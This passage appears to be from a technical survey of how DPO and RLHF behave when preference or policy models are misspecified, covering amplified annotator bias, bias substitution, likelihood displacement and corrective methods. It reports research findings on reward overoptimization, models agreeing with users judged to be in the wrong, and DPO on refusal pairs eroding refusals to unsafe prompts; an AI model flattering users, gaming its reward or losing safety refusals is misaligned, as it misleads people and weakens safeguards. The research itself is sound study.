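In the last row, the model fits the only pair in the data perfectly, so a test has no error to detect. Yet the trained policy gives the best response 9% of the time, down from 33% under the reference policy. A developer could discover this only by collecting comparisons that include response 2.

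## Which behaviours survive, distort or vanish in language models

The first-order conditions for DPO and reinforcement learning predict how trained language models behave. Most experiments relevant to these predictions were run for other purposes, so scarce data, failed optimisation, missing comparisons or biased labels may explain their results equally well.

### Predictions from the first-order conditions

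Let h be the reward gap that DPO's implicit reward assigns to a pair, q = σ(h) the predicted win rate and p the true one. At DPO's minimum,

Σ w (p − q) ∇h = 0.

Suppose one parameter shifts the log probability of every refusal by the same amount, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The condition then forces the average predicted win rate of refusals over other responses to equal the observed rate. A distinction should therefore survive, at least on average, if the model can express it and the data contain many comparisons between responses that differ in that way. This includes distinctions developers would rather remove, such as a preference for long responses.

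If the model cannot express a distinction, training assigns its reward to whatever correlated feature the model can adjust. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but training can change only length. Each pair has a long and a short response. In 30% of pairs only the long response is correct, in 10% only the short one is, and in the rest the two are equally accurate. Annotators then choose the long response 54.6% of the time, so DPO gives length a reward of 0.19. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a long response by about 6, even if the model's own long responses are no more accurate than its short ones. In that case, reinforcement learning on the exact reward would not change length, because it depends on the accuracy of the model's own responses.

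Rare behaviours can vanish under both DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In DPO, pairs that include them carry little weight, so errors on those pairs hardly affect the fit. In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, dropping a rare behaviour barely reduces the penalised reward. If the intended policy shows a behaviour 5% of the time, a policy that never shows it but is otherwise the same has a reverse KL of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. At β = 0.1, this lowers the penalised reward by 0.005, so a restricted policy will drop the behaviour for a small gain elsewhere.

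The DPO loss has no term for prompts that annotators never saw. Near the reference policy, the log probability of a response to such a prompt changes by approximately ∇log π_ref(y|x)·(θ − θ₀). The change depends on how similar the response's gradient is to the gradients of the responses that annotators compared, and this similarity need not reflect the response's quality.

### Attributes that annotators favour

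Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted known biases in a dataset to measure how much DPO would reproduce them. They took prompts and response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed each response with a first name coded by both gender and race. Four of sixty simulated annotators voted on each pair. On average, the annotators were biased by about 1 in log odds toward woman-coded names and by a similar amount toward Black-coded names. The table shows how often the policies used these names.

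| Model | Policy | Woman-coded | Black-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all parameters trained | Reference | 50% | 52% |
| | After DPO | 96% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank adapters | Reference | 47% | 52% |
| | After DPO | 97% | 99% |

Both distinctions survived, and training amplified them. This can happen even when the model class contains the optimal policy, because that policy multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(c/β) for a reward gap of c. The shift came from biased labels, which the policies learned faithfully, rather than from limited capacity. When Ferrara and colleagues added one number per attribute to the loss to absorb the annotators' shared bias, 81–95% of the shift disappeared, with the same models and data.

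With real annotators, this diagnosis is harder. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no one can tell from votes alone whether an attribute improves a response or everyone is just biased toward it. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting won by nearly the same margin, about 1 in log odds. DPO made the 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses 96 tokens longer on average, but raised its Markdown rate by only 3.5 percentage points, which is smaller than the uncertainty. If formatted responses in the data also tend to be longer, part of Markdown's advantage may come from length, and the two attributes would then not deserve equal rewards.

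### Preference collapse

A policy shows preference collapse when it gives a minority's preferred response far less often than the minority's share would suggest. This happened with the race-coded names. One group of 20 annotators leaned against white-coded names, which won about 33% of the votes on pairs that differed only in the name. After DPO, the smaller model used white-coded names less than 1% of the time.

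An unrestricted policy would also drop this mode at a small β, so the loss is not necessarily due to a restricted model class. With these votes, the optimum at β = 0.1 uses white-coded names about 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% at β = 1. A collapse at β = 1 would therefore be better evidence of projection error or failed optimisation. Before attributing any other loss of diversity under a KL penalty to the model class, researchers likewise need to know how much diversity the intended policy retains.

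A single policy also cannot serve both groups when the prompt does not identify the reader. Ferrara and colleagues point out that no policy can represent the part of a preference that depends on who is voting, however large the network is.

Both models moved further toward Black-coded names than toward woman-coded names, which doesn't fit the closed form. Annotators agreed more about gender-coded names than about race-coded ones, so the votes for woman-coded names should have been more lopsided and the shift toward them larger. The optimiser may have stopped early, or the two attributes may share parameters that training cannot adjust separately. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

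### Bias substitution

Developers often try to remove a bias by penalising it, but the penalty can also change features correlated with that bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where the penalty shifts another spurious feature without improving the true reward.

The training runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each score was reduced by λ for every 100 tokens in the response, and each value of λ was run with four random seeds.

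| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty must have changed both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words. But shorter responses also leave less room to work through a question, so redirected optimisation may not explain all of the loss in accuracy.

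This substitution can occur even when the policy is unrestricted. At the unrestricted optimum with KL coefficient β, subtracting λ times one feature from the reward changes the average of another by roughly −(λ/β) times their covariance. If confident responses tend to be shorter, a length penalty raises confidence even in a policy that could adjust the two separately. Lamparth and colleagues use this unrestricted optimum throughout their theory. Their experiment therefore supports the prediction that correlated features move together, but it does not show that the policy class was too small.

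Agreement with the user is another candidate for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. In the GRPO experiment, how often the model gave in to users did not change significantly, although this difference in length suggests that a length penalty might encourage agreement. A correlation in one set of responses does not reliably predict which feature will change during training.

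Ferrara and colleagues found a similar substitution in DPO. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with R-DPO, a variant that penalises length. With the penalty at its published strength, responses fell to 138 tokens, from 289 under the reference policy, while the Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

Correcting an average can also leave errors in individual prompts, as the first-order condition allows, and a developer who checks only the average would miss them. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. Across five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation on a set of general instructions fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four of the more recent reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation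 than before.

More elaborate checks on a fixed dataset can also fail. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four reference policies can give identical results on every such check, even one that includes the true reward, while the same correction succeeds for one policy and does harm for another. Detecting substitution requires measuring other features in the trained policy's own responses. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting biases reported enough of these measurements to rule out substitution.

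### Ranking accuracy after DPO

One sign that a preference has survived training is that the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Most preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. They also calculated the accuracy of the unrestricted optimum from the reference policy, β and the share of annotators who chose each response. On pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, four widely used models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of that accuracy.

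The reference policy explains much of the difficulty. Let c be the reference policy's log probability for the rejected response minus its log probability for the preferred one. The trained model gives the two responses equal probability when the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βc), so it ranks them correctly only if the loss is below that value. The loss starts at 0.693. At β = 0.1 and c = 50, which is possible when one response is much longer than the other, it would have to fall below 0.007.

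But the intended policy often should not reverse such a ranking. At β = 0.1 and c = 50, it does so only if the reward gap is greater than 5, which means more than 99.3% of annotators prefer the same response. The calculation in Chen, Malladi and colleagues allows for this, but its accuracy depends on the estimated share of annotators who prefer each response. When every recorded vote favours one response, they treat the true share as just below 100%. But if the true share is 73%, four annotators would all favour that response 29% of the time. The estimated optimum is therefore probably too high for datasets with few votes per pair.

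They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO. In one Pythia run, when validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Further training corrected more of them, but by then validation loss had begun to rise. The model class therefore contained policies that ranked many more training pairs correctly but generalised worse. This suggests that the training pairs stayed wrongly ranked because of early stopping and limited data, rather than projection error.

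Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of generated responses rose together, but once the parameters had moved far from those of the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Training on a fixed set of pairs does not constrain the probability of every other response the model might generate.

### Likelihood displacement

A DPO update can lower the probability of the preferred response. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log probabilities, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log probability falls more. The probability they lose goes to other responses.

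Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, using a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, while that of "Yes" rose substantially. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

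A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's internal vector is a single number, and each token's logit is its own constant plus that number times −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" or 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the number. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, raising the number by 2 changes them to 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model usually answers "Yes".

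Razin and colleagues generalise this example. A token gains the most when its output vector points in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction may remove most of the meaning they share, so a token with the opposite meaning can gain.

Razin and colleagues argue that displacement can occur even without limited capacity. Their mechanism does require shared parameters, because if each token had its own adjustable logit, a gradient step on one comparison would always make the preferred token more likely. A model with thousands of internal dimensions can give three tokens whatever probabilities are needed, but gradient descent moves along shared features and doesn't lead to the solution a developer would prefer. The experiments with one prompt do not test the weighted projection, which is the minimum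 of the DPO loss, because the loss on a single recorded vote has no minimum at finite parameters.

Displacement can also undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, with refusals preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a separate model chose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

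Several controls help identify the cause. Choosing randomly between two refusals gave similar results, so the separate model's preferences were not responsible. Training on different responses labelled by human raters avoided the problem, so the models could represent policies that refused more often. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar internal representations also prevented the drop. To measure similarity, Razin and colleagues summed the model's internal vectors over each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred response's sum.

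Comparing two refusals does not directly show whether to refuse, so poor coverage explains this case better than an inadequate model class does. However, these pairs affect the refusal rate only because refusals share parameters with other responses. In DPO's weighted projection, comparisons of some responses can also change the probabilities of others. Unlike that effect, displacement can occur even when the model class contains a policy that fits every comparison.

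### Prompts and responses outside the comparisons

DPO's implicit reward also has to generalise to prompts that annotators never saw. Gopalan and colleagues trained models either on pairs from the evaluation benchmark or on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change in ranking accuracy on RewardBench V2, a benchmark for reward models, relative to the original model.

| Model | DPO on benchmark pairs | DPO on UltraFeedback |
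|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +56% | +14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +77% | +14% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +55% | −8% |

The models generalised much better to new prompts from the same benchmark than across datasets. This is consistent with the prediction that the loss leaves behaviour on other prompts unconstrained, but the two datasets also differ in subject, style and what makes a response preferable. Any learned reward could fail under such a shift, even if its model class contains the true reward. Swamy and colleagues found stronger evidence of a weakness specific to implicit rewards. When they compared reward models, scores built from token log probabilities predicted held-out preferences less accurately. Their comparison does not show whether the weakness comes from the function class or from how training searches it.

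Another test changes the responses while keeping the labeller fixed. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used one preference model to label responses from UltraFeedback and from the model in training. They measured the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference answer, adjusting for length.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback responses | After DPO on its own responses |
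|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The results depend strongly on which responses the labeller compared, as a weighted projection would predict. But the two sources also cover different responses and provide different amounts of information about good ones, which could also explain the results. Zephyr's results favour this second explanation. After a first round on UltraFeedback responses, a second round on Zephyr's own responses raised its score to 33.3%, whereas another round on UltraFeedback raised it only to 23.8%. Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that weaker models first need diverse responses and later benefit more from high-quality ones. This explanation, based on coverage and how training progresses, would be plausible even if every target were realizable.

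### Experiments that vary capacity

A more direct test is to change the model class while keeping the data fixed. Gopalan and colleagues trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the blocks in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, they also tried training only the last block, or only a rank-4 adapter in that block's attention layers. They ran each configuration with 20 random seeds. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable blocks, but the gains diminished beyond 75%. AuxDPO, their modification of DPO, had its largest advantage when very few parameters were trainable.

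Projection error would produce this trend, but other causes could too. Gopalan and colleagues kept the optimisation settings fixed within each comparison, and a learning rate that suits the full network may be too low for an adapter. The RewardBench V2 experiments also had little data, with about 1,500 training prompts (80% of 1,870), whereas a rank-4 adapter on one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 16,384 parameters. A shortage of parameters alone is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, although the last block may receive features that do not separate the responses well.

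Where developers place the trainable parameters can matter more than how many there are. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, trained adapters on nine consecutive layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 comparisons. On held-out comparisons, adapters in the first nine layers reduced the DPO loss only from 0.693, its value for an untrained policy, to 0.692, but adapters in layers 13–21 reduced it to 0.675. Adapters in the middle layers also had a loss 0.0086 lower than adapters with the same number of parameters spread across all layers. Spreading about three times as many parameters across all layers gave no clear improvement over a well-chosen block.

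These differences may reflect the speed of learning rather than the best fit each class contains. Training made one pass through the data, and every loss stayed close to its starting value. Comparing the limits would require longer runs, with a learning rate tuned for each placement.

The same study found that a better fit doesn't guarantee better responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters in the middle layers had a lower loss than equally large adapters spread across all layers, but two language-model judges preferred the responses from the spread-out adapters. Even without noise, a model with a lower loss can give worse responses, because DPO minimises prediction error instead of maximising reward. However, the difference in loss was small, and the judges may have their own biases.

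Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning is mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews comparisons of low-rank and full fine-tuning in supervised learning. In one comparison, adapters of rank 16 and 64 on Llama-2-7B did worse than full fine-tuning at both continued pretraining and instruction following. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction following. The review also notes that adapters are more sensitive to the learning rate, so using the same rate for both methods can exaggerate the adapters' disadvantage.

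*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at minimal ranks. This may be partly because rewards convey little information, so a small adapter can store whatever training learns from them. Ferrara and colleagues likewise found nearly the same shift toward the planted names with adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model as with full training of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The models also differed in size and family, so this is only suggestive, but a preference between types of name is simple enough that it should survive a low-rank restriction.

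However, two methods can score equally and still reach different policies. In the spelling example, online DPO and reinforcement learning earned almost the same penalised reward with different policies. An adapter and a full network could also score equally while both fall short of the intended policy, so comparing them tests only the extra restriction that the adapter imposes.

### The objection that large networks are flexible enough

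Given these results, a critic could reasonably argue that misspecification of the policy class hardly matters for large language models. Most preference datasets are tiny compared with the networks. Each binary comparison carries at most one bit, so the 10,000 labels in the experiment by Chen, Dong and Zhang carry at most 10,000 bits, while their middle-layer adapters for Qwen2.5-7B had 3.2 million parameters. Under these conditions, a model can often fit the recorded choices using only part of its capacity, and what it learns about other prompts depends more on the data and the optimiser.

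This is a strong argument about the training pairs, but it does not establish that the class contains the intended policy, which specifies a distribution over all responses to every prompt. Lin and colleagues proved that a simple reward can imply a policy that no reasonably sized token-by-token model can represent. Small adapters are also more likely to reach the limits of a model class, as are long runs of reinforcement learning, which can score far more responses than human annotators could compare. Shi and colleagues found differences in the predicted direction when they froze half of a GPT-2 model, although their full-network control showed that slow convergence might have contributed.

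A more flexible model class also doesn't help when the preference model is wrong. In the language world-model experiment, a larger network would have had the same distorted target.

A flexible network can also behave as if it were restricted when training is short. In a linear approximation with squared loss, gradient descent learns each independent direction at a rate proportional to the strength of its signal. If one signal is 100 times as strong as another, training will have fitted only about 5% of the weaker one when it has fitted 99% of the stronger. If length has a strong signal and accuracy a weak, correlated one, the model will temporarily attribute to length some of the reward due to accuracy. This distortion resembles projection error, but longer training would remove it if the data were sufficient to separate the two features.

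For full-size networks trained on ordinary preference datasets, the experiments in this section point more often to biased labels, poor coverage and incomplete training than to an inadequate policy class. The case for projection error is stronger for small adapters, but none of these experiments isolates it.

### An experiment that would isolate projection error

Such an experiment would need a setting where researchers can calculate the intended policy exactly. They could take 10,000 prompts with eight fixed responses each, and treat the model's probabilities for those eight, rescaled to sum to one, as its policy. A fixed scoring function would be the true reward, which determines both the intended policy and the Bradley-Terry preferences.

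Training would use exact preference probabilities instead of sampled votes for each of the 28 pairs per prompt. Evaluation would use the same prompts, so generalisation would not affect the result.

| Other cause of error | How the design excludes it |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Exact probabilities replace sampled votes |
| Biased or noisy labels | The known reward determines every probability |
| Incomplete coverage | Every pair has a positive weight |
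| Failed optimisation | A second run has a target that the model can represent |

The second run is the essential control. Researchers would choose another setting θ′ of the same adapter and define a new true reward as β log(π_θ′/π_ref). The intended policy for this reward is π_θ′, which the model class contains, so any remaining error must come from optimisation. Taking θ′ from an earlier training run would help keep the two rewards similar in size and difficulty. They would tune the learning rate separately for each adapter and train from several starting points until the gradient was close to zero.

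They would then vary the rank of the adapter. Eight responses per prompt give seven independent reward gaps, or 70,000 across all prompts. A rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 parameters, so it cannot fit most possible reward functions exactly. If projection error matters, the error on the original reward should be larger than the control's error at low ranks, and the difference should shrink as the rank increases.

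Finally, they would repeat training with some pairs ten times as common as others. This should change the learned policy when the reward is not realizable, but not in the control. Reinforcement learning could serve as a benchmark, since with only eight responses its objective and gradient can be computed exactly. It would show how much penalised reward is lost because of the limited model class, and how much more is lost because of the projection DPO uses.

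The test is harder to extend to free-form text because nobody can enumerate all the responses. If the reward has a known maximum r_max, rejection sampling can still draw exact samples from the intended policy by generating responses from the reference policy and accepting each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this procedure would accept a zero-reward response only about once in 22,000 attempts. Sampling therefore takes many attempts when high-reward responses are rare, and a first test would probably need a larger β.

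## Methods that correct for misspecification

Most proposed corrections drop one assumption from the derivation of preference fine-tuning and keep the others, so a method that repairs one kind of misspecification may do nothing for another. The spelling example with ten-to-one data is a useful test because DPO converges to θ = 0.40 at β = 1, which is the wrong direction. Some corrections leave this reversal in place or make it worse.

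### A policy class that excludes the intended policy

AuxDPO, which Gopalan and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss but adds an auxiliary reward δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of every response. The predicted probability that y beats y′ becomes

σ( β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + δ(x, y) − δ(x, y′) ),

and training adjusts θ and δ together. Without restrictions, δ could explain all the preferences by itself, and θ would have no reason to move. AuxDPO therefore requires

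E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

δ must lie in the null space of the matrix of the reference policy's probability-weighted gradients. Two rewards that differ by such a δ are in the same equivalence class, so reinforcement learning reaches the same policy with either when β is large. The auxiliary rewards can account only for the part of the true reward that does not affect this policy.

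The proof for large β works like least squares. Near the reference policy, the implicit rewards are weighted sums of the gradients. Any reward function splits into such a sum plus a remainder uncorrelated with the gradients, just as data split into fitted values and residuals. The implicit rewards and the permitted δ can therefore reproduce any true reward together, which removes the misspecification. The loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted preferences are correct on every pair, however the pairs are weighted. At this minimum, the fitted part is the implicit reward of the policy that reinforcement learning would find. The argument needs comparisons that connect all the responses to a prompt, and it relies on the same large-β approximation as the analysis of DPO.

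In the spelling example, the constraint forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same auxiliary reward. The true reward gaps then determine the solution, which is βθ = −0.5 with an auxiliary reward 1.5 higher for responses 1 and 2 than for response 3. The solution is the same for ten-to-one data and equal weights. At β = 1, expected reward is 1.20 and penalised reward is 1.12, compared with 0.90 and 0.84 for DPO on the ten-to-one data, and 1.42 and 1.15 for reinforcement learning on the exact reward.

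The guarantee does not extend to small β. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 5, AuxDPO still gives βθ = −0.5, because its result does not depend on the reward of response 3. At β = 0.1 this makes response 2 almost certain, and expected reward falls from 2.67 under the reference policy to 2.02. Reinforcement learning on the exact reward could not end with a lower expected reward than the reference policy.

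### From the theorem to a training run

Nobody can store a δ for every possible response, so the practical version has one for each response in the data, or 2n numbers for n comparisons. It replaces the constraint with a penalty,

λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ [δ(x, y_w) ∇log π_ref(y_w|x) + δ(x, y_l) ∇log π_ref(y_l|x)] ‖²,

where the sum runs over the comparisons. The developer discards δ after training and keeps the policy. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues compute the penalty separately for each batch.

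The sum approximates an average under the reference policy only if that policy generated the responses, and it did not generate those in UltraFeedback. A more serious difference is the size of δ. In the theorem, δ has far more entries than the policy has parameters, so many values satisfy the constraint. In the training data it has only 2n entries, usually far fewer than the number of parameters. If the 2n gradients are linearly independent, the only exact solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation avoids this by keeping δ away from zero, so in a large model the auxiliary rewards probably violate the constraint to some extent, a case the theorem does not cover.

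Gopalan and colleagues trained all parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with four methods. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions with ten answer options each. They trained some models on UltraFeedback and others on 80% of MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct option as the preferred response. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability. The table shows how often the models generated the correct answer.

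| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO improved ranking accuracy on RewardBench V2 by 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, 43% for Llama 3.2 1B and 18% for Qwen3 0.6B, relative to the original models. DPO improved it by 14% for both Llama models and reduced it by 8% for Qwen3 0.6B. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. It did not always beat IPO, which had the larger gain on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.2 1B after training on UltraFeedback (15% against 13%).

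### Whether misspecification explains the gains

The best evidence that AuxDPO corrects misspecification comes from runs with very few trainable parameters, where it did significantly better than DPO. But AuxDPO was also 12 points ahead of DPO on MMLU-Pro in the full fine-tuning results above, where the policy class is as large as the architecture allows. IPO and DPOP closed 38% and 46% of that gap without auxiliary rewards, even though IPO shows the same reversal as DPO in the spelling example. A change of loss function can therefore produce much of the gain without a richer reward class.

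AuxDPO's lead was also more than twice as large after training on UltraFeedback as after training on MMLU-Pro. Projection error concerns how well the model fits the comparisons it was trained on, but the larger lead appeared on a benchmark unlike the training data. On biology questions, accuracy rose from 56% to 75% with AuxDPO and fell to 52% with DPO. The model is unlikely to have learned that much biology from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. It seems more plausible that training changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

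The auxiliary rewards could also work as a regulariser. Each one can absorb part of a noisy or unusual label, so training pushes the policy less strongly to fit that label. Training with λ = 0, or with a constraint built from random directions, would test this explanation. A comparison with two-stage RLHF would also be informative, since AuxDPO should approach it, but the published tables don't include that baseline. AuxDPO should also be much less sensitive than DPO to changes in the pair weights, but Gopalan and colleagues varied these only in the small example.

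### A preference model that may be wrong

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption by changing the objective. Its method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximises a policy's total preference, the probability that annotators prefer its response to one from the reference policy. This is the policy's average weighted Borda count, so it is defined even when no reward function fits the preferences.

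One way to estimate total preference is to fit a model ĝ(x, y, y′) of the probability that y beats y′ and apply it to new responses from the policy. This fails if ĝ is wrong. Another is to reweight the recorded choices by π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), where π̂_ref is an estimate of the policy that generated the data. This fails if π̂_ref is wrong. DRPO starts with the estimate based on ĝ and adds the average of

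½ [π(y₁|x)/π̂_ref(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x)/π̂_ref(y₂|x)] · (z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)),

where z is 1 if the annotator chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. If ĝ is right, z − ĝ averages zero for every pair, so errors in the ratios do no harm. If π̂_ref is right, the correction equals the error in the first estimate, on average, and cancels it. The estimate is therefore consistent if either model is right.

When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. If each error has a typical size of 0.1, the bias is of order 0.01. Xu and colleagues use this to bound how far the learned policy's total preference falls short of the best in its class. The bound is of order

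β + √(v/n) + (error of π̂_ref) × (error of ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. It does not require the class to contain an unrestricted optimum, so it allows misspecification of the policy class as well. It does require that no policy in the class gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. As with global coverage, that multiple can be astronomically large for language models.

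DRPO would avoid the reversal in the spelling example. A policy with probabilities of 0.476, 0.048 and 0.476 produces the ten-to-one data, and the three responses win 60%, 79% and 37% of comparisons against it. With a small enough β, DRPO would therefore choose response 2, although it would need to give each recorded choice of that response a weight of up to 21. In the college-admissions example, DRPO would still rank essay advice above grant information, because it correctly estimates win rates, which do not reflect how much each user cares.

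DPO's implicit reward can be misspecified, and the reversal follows from that misspecification. It is therefore misleading for Xu and colleagues to list DPO as robust to a misspecified reward model on the grounds that it does not fit one separately.

The DRPO paper tested the estimator on film reviews written by a 125-million-parameter model, where the true total preference was 0.681. Random numbers served as the wrong ĝ, and the model before fine-tuning served as the wrong π̂_ref. When both were wrong, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons, but it became much smaller when either one was right. In full training runs, GPT-4o-mini preferred DRPO's summaries to those of DPO and PPO. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but was about level with DPO.

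The ratios are the method's main weakness on long responses because they multiply across tokens. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Xu and colleagues clip large ratios to control the variance, but clipping brings back some bias when ĝ is wrong, so the practical version is not fully doubly robust.

### Less variance around the same limit

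Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) has a more modest aim. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, accept that the reward model or DPO policy is misspecified and try to estimate its limit more precisely. They first train a more flexible auxiliary model of the preferences. The loss then has three parts:

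- the ordinary loss on the recorded choices
- minus the loss on the same pairs, averaged over the choices the auxiliary model predicts
- plus that same average on new pairs from the reference policy, which need no human labels.

If the reference policy generated the original pairs, the last two parts have the same expected value, so the limit does not change. The subtraction removes the chance variation that comes from which pairs the sample contains. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO's variance is lower than the ordinary estimator's by

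(1/n) A⁻¹HA⁻¹,

apart from smaller terms and an error that depends on the auxiliary model. A is the curvature matrix from the sandwich formula, and H is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. In a correctly specified model the reduction is zero, because the average gradient is then zero for every pair and there is no such variation to remove.

In the spelling example, variation in the pair counts contributes 0.093 of the 0.331 in B. VRPO would remove that part if it had a perfect auxiliary model and plenty of new pairs from the policy that generated the data. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would then fall from 0.062 to 0.053. The 95% interval would narrow from 0.28–0.52 to 0.30–0.50, but the estimate would still be 0.40, which has the wrong sign.

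Ye and colleagues also conclude that lower variance brings the policy's expected reward closer to the optimum. Their formula includes the curvature of expected reward at the limit but omits the slope, which is zero at the policy with the highest reward but generally not at a misspecified limit. The curvature can also have the wrong sign for their conclusion. In the spelling example, expected reward curves upward at θ = 0.40, so lower variance by itself would slightly reduce the average reward.

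On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, VRPO's responses beat the baselines' in 77–81% of comparisons. The theorem implies only a smaller sampling error around an unchanged limit. Gains this large therefore suggest that either sampling error was a large part of the baselines' problem or the extra model and data helped in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

### A reward model that cannot represent the true reward

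A misspecified reward model fits best on the responses that annotators compared, but reinforcement learning moves the policy toward other responses. The fitted reward may keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a change in the input distribution of a misspecified model. Their remedy is to refit the reward model as the policy moves, giving each old comparison the weight

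π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / [π₁(y_w|x) π₁(y_l|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ the policy that generated the data. The weighted loss has the same expected value as the loss on new pairs from the current policy, so the refit needs no new labels. The weights can depend on the responses alone because the annotators' choice probabilities cancel.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons and no weight above W, the learned reward model's loss under the current policy exceeds that of the best model in its class by at most on the order of W/√N, for standard model classes. This bound goes to zero as N grows, even though the class excludes the true reward. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the policy converges to an optimum.

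Suppose a reward model in the spelling example has the same restriction as the policy class. Reweighting the ten-to-one data to match a uniform policy multiplies the weight of pair 1–3 by 0.49 and the weights of the other pairs by 4.9. This makes the weights equal and moves the fit from 0.40 to −0.43. If the developer repeats the reweighting as the policy changes, with β = 1 and the original reference policy, the result approaches −0.87. Online DPO reaches the same limit but needs new labels.

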